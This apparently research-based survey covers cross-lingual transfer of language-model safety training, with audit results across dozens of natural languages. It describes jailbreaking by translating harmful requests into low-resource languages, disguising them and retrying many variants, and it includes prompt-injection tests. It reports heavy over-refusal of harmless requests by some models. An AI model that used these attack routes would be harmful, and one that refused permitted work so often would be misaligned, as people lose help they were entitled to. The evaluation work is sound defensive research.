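# Safety training across natural, constructed and synthetic languages: methods tried and evaluation results

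## What it means for safety training to carry over to another language

Cross-lingual transfer of safety training is the extent to which a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in some languages also refuses them in others. Safety training is the stage after pretraining in which a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Researchers designed most of its methods for English and a few other high-resource languages, which have a lot of text for training models, but the models can read and write many more languages. Researchers have therefore tested refusal in low-resource languages, which have little such text; constructed languages such as Esperanto and Toki Pona; existing languages with the letters of each word reversed; and languages that a program derives from an existing one by a fixed rule.

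When refusal fails to carry over, someone who wants harmful help can translate the request into a language where the model refuses less often. People who ordinarily write in that language also get weaker protection than English speakers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a case in Hausa, a West African language, in which the model GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

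### Pretraining, then safety training

In pretraining, the developer collects a large body of text in many languages, most of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. English usually makes up the largest share. The developer does not label which sentences are translations of one another. The model learns each language from whatever text is available in it, and tends to learn a language better when there is more text. A pretrained model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful ones.

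Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write prompts with the answers they want and the developer trains the model to produce those answers. For safety training, some of the prompts ask for harmful things and the wanted answer is a refusal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to make the InstructGPT models, forerunners of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

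Preference training uses annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gathered separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two responses. The core dataset held about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

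Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Each update widens the gap in probability between the two answers, measured relative to the model before DPO. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B that was fine-tuned on UltraChat-200k, a set of conversations, and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of English preference data. The paper uses this model because its training data is open. According to the paper, most developers do not disclose how they carried out preference training, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included languages other than English.

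### Three meanings of "unseen language"

Researchers use the phrase "unseen language" for situations that differ a good deal.

A language may be absent from safety training yet plentiful in pretraining. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (2024), which studied general instruction-following, trained a Llama 3 model on prompts in European languages and left out Chinese, although Chinese text is plentiful online. A language left out of a training run and used only for testing is called a held-out language. Safety experiments test transfer most directly when the held-out language is plentiful in pretraining, because the model can already understand the request and the test is whether it refuses.

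A language may also be scarce in pretraining. Tests in low-resource natural languages cover this case, and tests in Esperanto and Toki Pona largely do too, since people have written in both for years and some of that text is on the web. The model may not understand such a language well. The language is also likely to be missing from the safety data, so a bad result from a released model could come from either shortage. To separate the two, researchers need to control the safety data in an experiment. *The Language Barrier* (2024) translated English preference data into high- and low-resource languages, trained models on it with SFT and with RLHF, and compared their responses to malicious prompts.

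Finally, some languages have never been written before, such as those generated by rules, and reversed text comes close to this. The model has to work out the meaning from an explanation or examples in the prompt, or from further training. These languages test whether refusal depends on a request's meaning or on its familiar form. They are only partly new if a program derives them from English by an invertible rule, because the rule preserves the meaning of the English, and a model that works out the rule can recover the original text.

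### Attack success, over-refusal and incomprehension

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive harmful help. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, write it as

ASR = Σ I(Q) / |D|

where D is the set of harmful test requests and I(Q) equals 1 if the model's output complies with request Q and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Studies differ mainly in how they compute I. Some researchers search the output for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and count the rest as successes. Others have a second language model, a judge model, read each output and label it. The two methods can give different rates for the same outputs, and a list of English phrases would miss a refusal written in Swahili.

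Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Lin and colleagues call it "overkill" and give the example of a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Either ASR or over-refusal can mislead on its own, because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

Both together can also mislead. Suppose researchers send a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in English, then send the same requests in language X, which the model reads poorly.

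| Outcome | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmful help | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful request, refusal | 95 | 30 |
| Harmful request, confused or off-topic reply | 0 | 65 |
| Harmless request, useful answer | 92 | 28 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 8 | 7 |
| Harmless request, confused or off-topic reply | 0 | 65 |

The ASR is 5% in both languages, and over-refusal is 8% in English and 7% in X. Safety training may have carried over less well than these figures suggest. If a confused reply means that the model did not understand the request, it understood only 35 of the harmful requests in X and gave harmful help with 5 of those, or 14%, nearly three times the English rate.

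*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested models on 32 harmful requests written in a standard text encoding and sorted the outputs into refusals, harmful answers and an "unclear" class that included failures to understand. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests and unclear ones to 91%, while the more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% and no unclear ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless control question in the encoding, so its low rate of harmful answers reflected an inability to read the requests. Researchers who tested models in Esperanto and Toki Pona added an understanding rate to detect such failures.

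Developers also run filters that flag or block inputs and outputs, as Wei and colleagues note, so a harmless output sometimes comes from neither refusal nor confusion. A blocked response is evidence about the filter, but a tester using a company's public interface may not be able to tell it from a refusal by the model. The model's own words also do not always show whether it refused or was confused. In English transcripts published by Bai and colleagues, their safety-trained model replied to "Why are liberals so stupid?" by saying that it did not understand. It had almost certainly understood, and the reply worked as a polite refusal.

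### From an early claim to "mismatched generalisation"

In 2023 Wei and colleagues wrote that safety training "is claimed to generalize across languages", citing two 2022 papers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI paper supports a narrower claim. Ouyang and colleagues trained on almost entirely English data, with mostly English-speaking annotators, and found that the largest InstructGPT model could follow some instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, the model wrote one in French. GPT-3, the model before this training, produced a list of further story prompts. The researchers picked such prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in another language.

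The InstructGPT team took the result as a sign that alignment methods might sometimes produce the wanted behaviour on inputs that no human had supervised. But the behaviour that carried over to French was following instructions. InstructGPT generally complied with harmful requests, and the team left refusal training to later work, so the frog story is not evidence about whether refusal also carries over.

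Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on harmlessness comparisons, so their paper covers refusal. They trained it in English with crowdworkers in the United States. When they asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the model cited American law and opinion polls, and they thought this was probably because of who had trained it and in what language.

Wei and colleagues proposed a competing hypothesis, which they called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining draws on a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model gains abilities in areas that the safety data does not cover. It can answer a harmful request in one of those areas but has had no practice in refusing it. If this is right, refusal should be least reliable in languages that the model reads well but the safety data omits. Harmful help should be rare in languages that the model hardly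 reads, but only because it cannot understand the request well enough to help. As models grow and learn to read more languages, some of those languages should become dangerous unless safety training keeps up, much as GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not close the gap and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard, since a filter cannot flag text it cannot read.

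Their evidence was indirect, as they acknowledged, because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude had not released the models for inspection. Their main demonstration also used an encoding that few people write in. Results may differ for French or Hindi, because a model may link the words of two human languages closely enough that a refusal learned in one applies in the other. The original claim and the hypothesis differ on whether refusal depends on the meaning of a request or on its wording, and the most direct way to test this is to translate the same requests into other languages.

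### The translation studies of 2023

Three teams tested in 2023 whether safety training carries over to other languages. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful English prompts and sent them to GPT-4. According to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and under 15% of the time in high-resource ones. The review also says that Deng and colleagues studied both users who come across harmful content by accident when asking in their own language and users who attack the model on purpose. They found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Wang and colleagues built XSafety, a test set of 28,000 items on 14 safety issues in 10 languages.

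*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reprints harmlessness scores from Wang and colleagues (higher is better). The table shows scores for five of the ten languages, and each model's average over all the languages in which it has a score.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Japanese | Bengali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
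| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 70.1 | 78.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama-2 | 85.4 | 73.5 | 63.5 | 71.0 | – | 77.5 |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 89.4 | 36.8 | 60.2 | 18.4 | 69.3 |

Every model did best in English, which is evidence against the claim that safety behaviour simply generalises across languages. The largest drop from English ranged from about 20 points for Google's PaLM-2 to more than 75 for Vicuna, an open model. Because an average can hide a large drop, Yong and colleagues want researchers to report the score for the worst language alongside the mean. ChatGPT, for example, has a better average than PaLM-2 but a lower worst score.

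Scarcity of text does not explain the whole pattern. PaLM-2 scored lower in Japanese, which has abundant text, than in Bengali, and its Chinese and Bengali scores were almost equal. Lemofouet and colleagues list several causes from the literature: uneven coverage in pretraining, too little preference data from native speakers, and poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety. Translation also causes problems, because some harmful requests change meaning when translated and English test sets omit culture-specific harms.

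These studies are substantial evidence against the strong form of the claim for 2023 models. Developers have since retired or replaced those models, so little can be inferred about current systems from these results. The section on released models gives current rates.

### How much safety research covers other languages

The 2025 survey also counted how many safety papers covered languages other than English. Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2020 to 2024 for abstracts with the words "safe" or "safety", and read nearly 300 papers. They discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. Among the rest, the number of papers on English alone rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while the number that covered another language, with or without English, rose from 1 to 35.

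The researchers describe a widening gap, which grew from 5 papers to 83 in absolute terms. Papers that reached beyond English made up about 24% of the total in 2023 and 23% in 2024, so their share held steady while the field grew. The survey covers computational linguistics venues, where the researchers expected the widest range of languages, and leaves out machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. A count across all venues might well show a larger share of English-only papers.

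English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Other languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, so readers have to guess which languages a finding about refusal is meant to cover.

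Developers' own reports had a similar gap. Yong and colleagues found published system reports for 24 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Of these 24 models, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 had reports describing safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

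## Tests of released models in natural languages

### How a translation audit works

Researchers usually test a released model with a translation audit, in which they send it the same harmful requests in English and other languages and compare its answers. They start from a published set of English requests. Many use HarmBench, whose standard part has 200 short, direct requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. AdvBench, an older set, has 520.

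Next, testers translate the requests. XSafety, one of the 2023 test sets, was machine-translated and then professionally proofread in two rounds. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), its makers inspected a random tenth of the translations, and more than 99% of those passed. Proofreading on that scale is expensive, so audits in dozens of languages tend to rely on language models for translation, and these may refuse to translate harmful text.

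A bad translation can make the attack success rate (ASR) misleadingly low or high. If it weakens or garbles the request, the model's answer may be harmless or off-topic, which lowers the ASR. But a translation can also obscure the word that would have made the model refuse, which raises the ASR.

The researchers then send each request to the model, usually at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeat runs give much the same answer. A judge model labels the answers. Judge models have their own safety training, which can make them refuse to label an answer. In *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to label 34 of 800 answers, and Dahir labelled those by hand. The researchers then work out a rate for each language and compare it with the English rate.

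Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. On HarmBench, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.5% of requests in English and 49.5% in Telugu, a language of southern India. The rates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B were 2% in English and 39.5% in Swahili. Two commercial models showed no such rise, with rates across the ten languages of 3% to 8% for GPT-4o and 1.5% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4, whose English rate tied for its highest.

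The rate of unsafe answers depends a good deal on the requests. On AdvBench, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 1% in every language, while Llama-3.1-70B's rate in Telugu was 35%. Atil and colleagues reported only the share of unsafe answers, so their results do not show how many of the other answers were refusals and how many were confused replies.

### English is not always the safest language

The largest of these audits uses MSafeTemp, a collection of prompts that Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag made for *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). They removed the words that made each English request harmful, leaving a template with gaps, then used a language model to translate the template and fill the gaps in the new language. They turned the 200 HarmBench requests into about 174,000 prompts in 60 languages, or nearly 2,900 per language.

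They sent these prompts to eight models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives ASR and over-refusal on the HarmBench prompts, in percent. "English template" means English prompts that went through the same process without translation, and the last three columns are averages over languages. Localised prompts, which name people, groups or events of the target culture, are discussed later.

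| Model | Original English | English template | Translated | Localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
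| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

Olmo-3.1-32B is the clearest case of refusal that does not carry over from English to other languages. It gave harmful help with none of the 200 original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because with no failures in 200 attempts, the true English rate is probably below 2%. Someone who tested only in English would conclude that Olmo was as safe as Qwen3.5-27B, which stayed below 1% in both English and translation.

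Llama-3.3-70B failed most often in English, at 13.0% compared with 5.3% in translation. Part of that difference comes from the rewriting, because the English templates lowered the rate to 8.0% before any translation, so the fairer comparison is 8.0% with 5.3%. The original English figure is also based on only 26 failures, so its margin of error is about five points either way.

The high English rate seems to be real, since Atil and colleagues found almost the same rate, 13.5%, for the earlier Llama-3.1-70B on HarmBench. The two studies differ much more in other languages. In Bengali, Atil and colleagues measured 38% for Llama-3.1-70B, while Neuwinger and colleagues measured 14.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. In Swahili, the rates were 33% and 10.5%. Meta may have improved the model between the two versions, but the studies also used different judge models and prompts, so comparing them cannot show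 whether it did.

Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test in 44 languages with 500 requests from WildGuardMix, where nearly all the harmful requests come with a pretext, such as a role-play or a research project. Olmo, Gemma and the two original Apertus models gave harmful help 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on the translated requests as on the English originals. Olmo's rate rose from 2.8% to 10.7%, and Gemma's rose from 0.8% to 3.2%, although Gemma had done slightly better in translation on HarmBench. Llama again did worst on the English templates. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS stayed at or below about 0.5%.

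Qwen3.5's refusal did not weaken outside English on either set, which suggests that such weakening is not inevitable. The results do not show why, and Alibaba did not publish the model's training data. The low rates could come from safety training in many languages, or from training in a few languages that transferred well to others.

### What an average over 60 languages hides

Olmo's average is 13.7%, but its rates are much higher in some languages. The table gives the ASR and over-refusal percentages for Olmo-3.1-32B and Llama-3.3-70B in nine languages, with the template version for English.

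| Language | Olmo ASR | Olmo over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| French | 2.4 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| Dutch | 6.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 27.8 |
| Japanese | 9.7 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| Nepali | 17.3 | 2.6 | 15.7 | 2.8 |
| Hungarian | 21.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Greek | 24.4 | 1.3 | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| Bengali | 25.1 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 1.2 |
| Albanian | 25.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

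Olmo's rate in Albanian was more than ten times its rate in French. English was Llama's weak point only on average, because its rate in about a quarter of the other languages was higher than the 8.0% for the English template. In Japanese, Bengali and Nepali, its rate also exceeded the 13.0% for the original requests.

A low average can hide high rates in individual languages. Apertus-v1.5-8B averaged about 2% in translation but reached 11.1% in Hausa and an even higher rate in Yoruba.

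The weak languages differ from model to model. Hungarian was one of Olmo's worst languages and the worst for Apertus-70B, at 24.0%, but Llama's rate there was only 1.2%. The amount of text online doesn't explain much on its own either. Greek and Hungarian have far more than Amharic, yet Olmo's rate in Amharic was only 7.8%. This low rate may partly reflect poor understanding, because the researchers scored garbled answers along with the rest in the HarmBench runs.

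Averages over requests also depend on how many requests of each type the test set contains. Neuwinger et al. and Atil et al. both found models weakest on cybercrime and misinformation and strongest on harassment, so the same model would look safer on a test set with more harassment requests.

An attacker can also keep trying. Each HarmBench request had about 870 translated variants across the 60 languages. For Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B, at least one variant got harmful help for every request that the model refused in its original wording. Even for Qwen3.5-27B, with its average of 0.4%, at least one variant worked for 42% of such requests. This measure is cumulative, so any model will look worse after 870 attempts than after one, but it is closer to what an attacker with a translation program can do.

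In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 test sets published between 2019 and 2026 and found that reporting only the average is a common fault. Only 7 of the 27 safety test sets focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 that measure general ability.

### Models that refuse too much

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an ASR of 0.5% or less on both sets of translated prompts, but it also refused 32% of the harmless requests based on HarmBench and 45% of those based on WildGuardMix. The harmless requests put safe words into the same templates as the harmful ones, so a model that reacts to phrasing will refuse many of them. GPT-OSS-20B was no better in English, where it refused 36% of the HarmBench-based requests. Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5% of these, which shows that a low ASR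 does not require so much refusal, though it refused 17% of the WildGuardMix-based ones.

These rates are probably too high. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked speakers with experience in AI safety to check the labels, the raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because they thought a softened or fictional version of a request was still harmful. Refusing such a request is not clearly a mistake. GPT-OSS also ran out of space while reasoning on about a quarter of the harmless WildGuardMix prompts, which the researchers left out. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole difference between GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 on HarmBench, since both models received the same prompts.

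Differences in over-refusal help to explain the differences in ASR in the language table. In English, Olmo refused 11.7% of harmless requests and almost never helped with harmful ones. In Greek, it refused 1.3% of harmless requests and helped with 24.4% of harmful ones. Llama refused harmless requests most often in Dutch, where its ASR was lowest, and hardly ever in English or Japanese, where its ASR was high. Apertus-v1.5-8B refused 33% of harmless requests in English and none in Hausa.

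Over-refusal usually fell as the ASR rose, so a change of language seems to alter how readily a model refuses any request, harmful or harmless. If the model had only become worse at telling the two apart, over-refusal would have risen or stayed level. The pattern does not always hold. In Armenian, Olmo refused no harmless requests, yet its ASR was only 9.3%. Poor understanding of a language can also keep both rates low.

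### Translated and localised prompts

A translated request usually keeps its English setting, so it suits a test of transfer but misses harms that exist only in one place.

Neuwinger and colleagues made localised prompts from the same templates. They listed local groups, organisations, events and institutions for each language, and a language model inserted these into the gaps in the templates where they fitted. For example, the localised version of a Swiss German prompt about discrimination in hiring names asylum seekers instead of the older people in the ordinary version.

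Local names mostly made attacks less successful, although one might expect them to get past a model that learned to refuse in English. In a comparison of matched prompts, localisation lowered the ASR for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. It raised the ASR for Apertus-8B and for an instruction-tuned version of Olmo. Matched prompts are needed because local names fitted only 27% of the HarmBench templates, so the averages in the first table cover different requests.

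The harm labels may partly explain this result. The researchers assigned them to the English originals and carried them over to every variant, but they acknowledge that a real extremist group or a regional slur can make a request more serious than its label suggests. If this was common, models may have refused localised prompts more often because those prompts were more harmful, and the lower ASR would be weak evidence of how well models handle local harms.

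Localised prompts also exposed different failures. When the researchers changed only the names in a prompt, local and generic names led to harmful help about equally often. But of the requests that got harmful help with at least one kind of name, just 40–45% got it with both. Of those that got it with only one kind, about 45% did so with local names.

Some of this disagreement probably has nothing to do with culture. Different generic words in the same template also gave different results. On HarmBench, at least 83% of the harmful answers came from templates that worked with only some of their generic fillings. Any change of wording exposes some new failures. The results support adding localised prompts to a test, but they do not show that the models failed because they lacked local knowledge.

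In a few languages, localisation did worsen results for nearly every model. In Hausa, seven of the eight models had a higher rate on localised prompts than on translated ones. The rate rose from 11.0% to 19.9% for Llama and from 11.1% to 38.6% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. The localised and translated prompts are not matched pairs, and each language had only about 170 localised prompts on average, but the increase for Apertus is too large to attribute to sampling.

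The quality of the prompts is a bigger worry for such languages. The speakers who checked the labels also rated how natural the wording was, giving an average of 4.4 out of 5. They covered 11 of the 60 languages (English, Chinese and nine others from Europe), with only one or two raters for each. Greek scored lowest, at 3.4, and raters complained of literal translations and awkward grammar. No speaker checked Albanian, Bengali or Hausa, so some of the highest rates in the study come from translations checked only by language models.

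### Attacks written for one country

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries, with one language each, and is based on local harms instead of English requests. For each country, a language model searched the web for local forms of crime, hate speech, misinformation and other harms, and two native speakers chose among its suggestions. One Korean request is about fraud with *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent.

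The researchers then used another model to disguise each request, for instance as a message from an official, and kept versions that had already worked on one of three other models. This gave 450 attacks per country. Because the requests were disguised, the resulting rates are not comparable with those for plain translated requests. The researchers also counted partial or indirect help as a success. The table shows the ASR in percent for six of the ten large models they tested, in six of the countries.

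| Model | US (English) | Türkiye (Turkish) | India (Hindi) | Spain (Spanish) | South Korea (Korean) | UAE (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 | 29.1 | 40.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 31.3 | 35.8 | 48.2 | 38.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 30.9 | 36.7 | 45.8 | 61.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 33.8 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 45.3 | 63.8 |
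| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 68.7 |
| Average of all ten models | 34.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 52.8 | 57.0 |

The model mattered more than the country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped with a smaller share of attacks in its worst country than GPT-5.4 did in its best. On average, the models helped least often with the American attacks, but much of the gap between the American and Turkish averages comes from Grok 4.20, which helped with 3.1% of the American attacks and 31.3% of the Turkish ones. Without Grok, the averages are 38.0% for the American attacks and 39.9% for the Turkish ones.

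The order of the countries does not follow the amount of text in each language, since the average for Spanish is higher than for Turkish or Hindi. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, with one language per country, they could not separate the effect of the language from that of the local subject matter. Each country also had its own attacks, and those for the UAE may have been better. The study is good evidence that a model's American score does not reliably predict its score elsewhere, but weak evidence about transfer between languages.

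A second part of the study tested whether models notice a local taboo inside an ordinary request, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where people associate them with death. Knowing a culture did not by itself make a model refuse harmful requests about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed out the most taboos, 76%, but gave harmful help with 43% of the attacks on average. Grok 4.20 pointed out only 25% of the taboos but helped with fewer attacks, 31%.

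Choi and colleagues also tested 27 local models, built for particular countries. Unlike most audits, theirs counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately. The ten large models produced almost none. Among the local models, those with a lower ASR tended to give more such replies (correlation −0.81). Some negative correlation is inevitable, because a reply counted as irrelevant or incoherent cannot also count as a successful attack. But of the seven local models with an ASR below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals. CroissantLLM, a French–English model, had an ASR of 8% and scored near chance on a general knowledge test.

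### Languages that the models read poorly

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Faruna interprets this as refusal being weaker in languages with less text.

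The design cannot support that reading, because the requests differed in more than language. The English requests were blunt questions. Faruna wrote the others directly in each language and placed them in familiar settings, such as a scene with a traditional ruler or a collection of folklore. Such a pretext can make a model more compliant in English too. Faruna argues that language is the main factor, but the published results include no rate for English requests with the same settings or for blunt requests in the African languages.

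The scoring program looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could miss refusals in the African languages. It also treated any answer under 20 words as a likely refusal, which could make it count too many refusals. With only 14 requests per language, a single answer moves the rate by seven percentage points, and a second test could easily rank the four languages differently.

Faruna also proposes a measure of lost refusal, called refusal centroid drift:

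RCD(L) = 1 − R(L) / R(English)

Here R is the refusal rate in a language. By this formula, Igala would score 1 − 0.35/0.90, or about 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is 0.90 minus 0.35, and the values for the other three languages are also plain differences. In four documented cases, Gemini gave harmful help after refusing the English version, but the study is too small to estimate how often this happens.

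Dahir's Somali study is better designed for its size. It uses 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and Dahir, a native speaker, verified the translations. The requests are not disguised, and only the language changes. The judge model sorted answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear replies. With 100 requests per language, the counts are also percentages.

| Model | Refused in English | Harmful help in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
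|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Refusal rates fell by 40 to 93 points, far more than chance could produce with 100 pairs. Harmful help did not rise by a similar amount, and for Aya-23-8B, a multilingual Cohere model that does not officially support Somali, it fell from 17 answers to 4. Most of the lost refusals were replaced by replies in the wrong language, repeated phrases or answers to some other question. Among the answers that made sense, Gemma still refused in 60 of 70 and Qwen in 25 of 29, while Llama refused in 7 of 19.

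Dahir then sent the models 50 harmless requests in Somali to see whether they could use the language at all. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully. The other three models did so for 2% or less, and Aya refused 34%. Dahir ran three of the four models in compressed versions that fit on an ordinary computer, which may have made their Somali worse. For the models with almost no useful Somali, the low refusal rate is weak evidence of whether safety training carried over.

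Gemma had the best Somali of the four models and refused most often. Dahir reread all 30 Somali answers that counted as harmful help and found only nine that were coherent and mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which had given no harmful help in English.

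## Reports from developers, safety institutes and industry bodies

### A joint exercise in ten languages

Researchers who audit dozens of languages usually leave the labelling to a judge model because they cannot find speakers of every language. Governments can find them more easily. Several have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI models, and some of these institutes pooled their native speakers for an exercise led by Singapore. The other participants were institutes and government offices from the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Canada, Kenya, Japan, South Korea and Australia. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

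The exercise covered two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B). The models were tested in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, which include low-resource languages but no constructed ones. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the testing ran up to February 2025, so the results describe models that are now old.

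The English set had 699 prompts, a few of them harmless. Of these, 251 were prompt injections, in which a user tries to make the model break an earlier instruction, such as to keep a password secret. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Native speakers checked the translations, more than 6,000 in all. Some languages had only part of the set. Cantonese had 148 prompts and Farsi had 248, and neither included any prompt injections.

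Annotators marked a response as acceptable if it was safe and relevant, and separately marked whether it was a refusal. The mean acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. The institutes call the models A and B and do not disclose which is which. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none fell more than about 10 to 15 points below it. The gap between the two models was sometimes larger, at up to 31 points in a single category in Kiswahili.

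The clearest safety gap between English and other languages was in resistance to prompt injections. In Japan's own run, injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team found 98 cases where an injection worked only in Korean and 29 where it worked only in English. In French, both models did 8 to 10 points worse than in English on injections, but the average gap over all prompts was about one point.

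This is weak evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests, because a model that reveals a password has followed the wrong instruction, which is a different failure from giving harmful help. The institutes also put the system's instructions and the user's text into a single message, which gave the model less information about which instruction should take priority. The Cantonese tests, which included no injections, showed no significant gap with English. But the Cantonese prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property, and models did best on intellectual property in most languages.

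Refusal rates varied more than acceptability. In Mandarin, one model refused 44% of the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, and the other refused 23%. In French, both refused about 60% of all prompts. Most refusals included reasons or a legal alternative. Refusals in Farsi were often indirect. When asked about creating malware, Model B explained in English that this was unethical, but in Farsi it gave general information about software development without mentioning malware. Both answers are safe, but the Farsi one doesn't show whether the model detected the harm.

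The Telugu annotator labelled many responses harmless because the model had misunderstood the request and given an unrelated answer. Models also often replied in another language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and one answered half the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. A model that replies to Telugu prompts in English may be using refusals it learned in English. That would be a form of transfer, but of little use to someone who reads only Telugu.

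Translation and local law changed what some prompts tested. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. The Cantonese annotator judged responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired, so a request for the full text of "The Waste Land" was no longer harmful.

### How often the judge model agreed with people

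A third model labelled the same responses as the human annotators. The table gives the share of cases in which the two differed.

| Language | Disagreement between judge model and people |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
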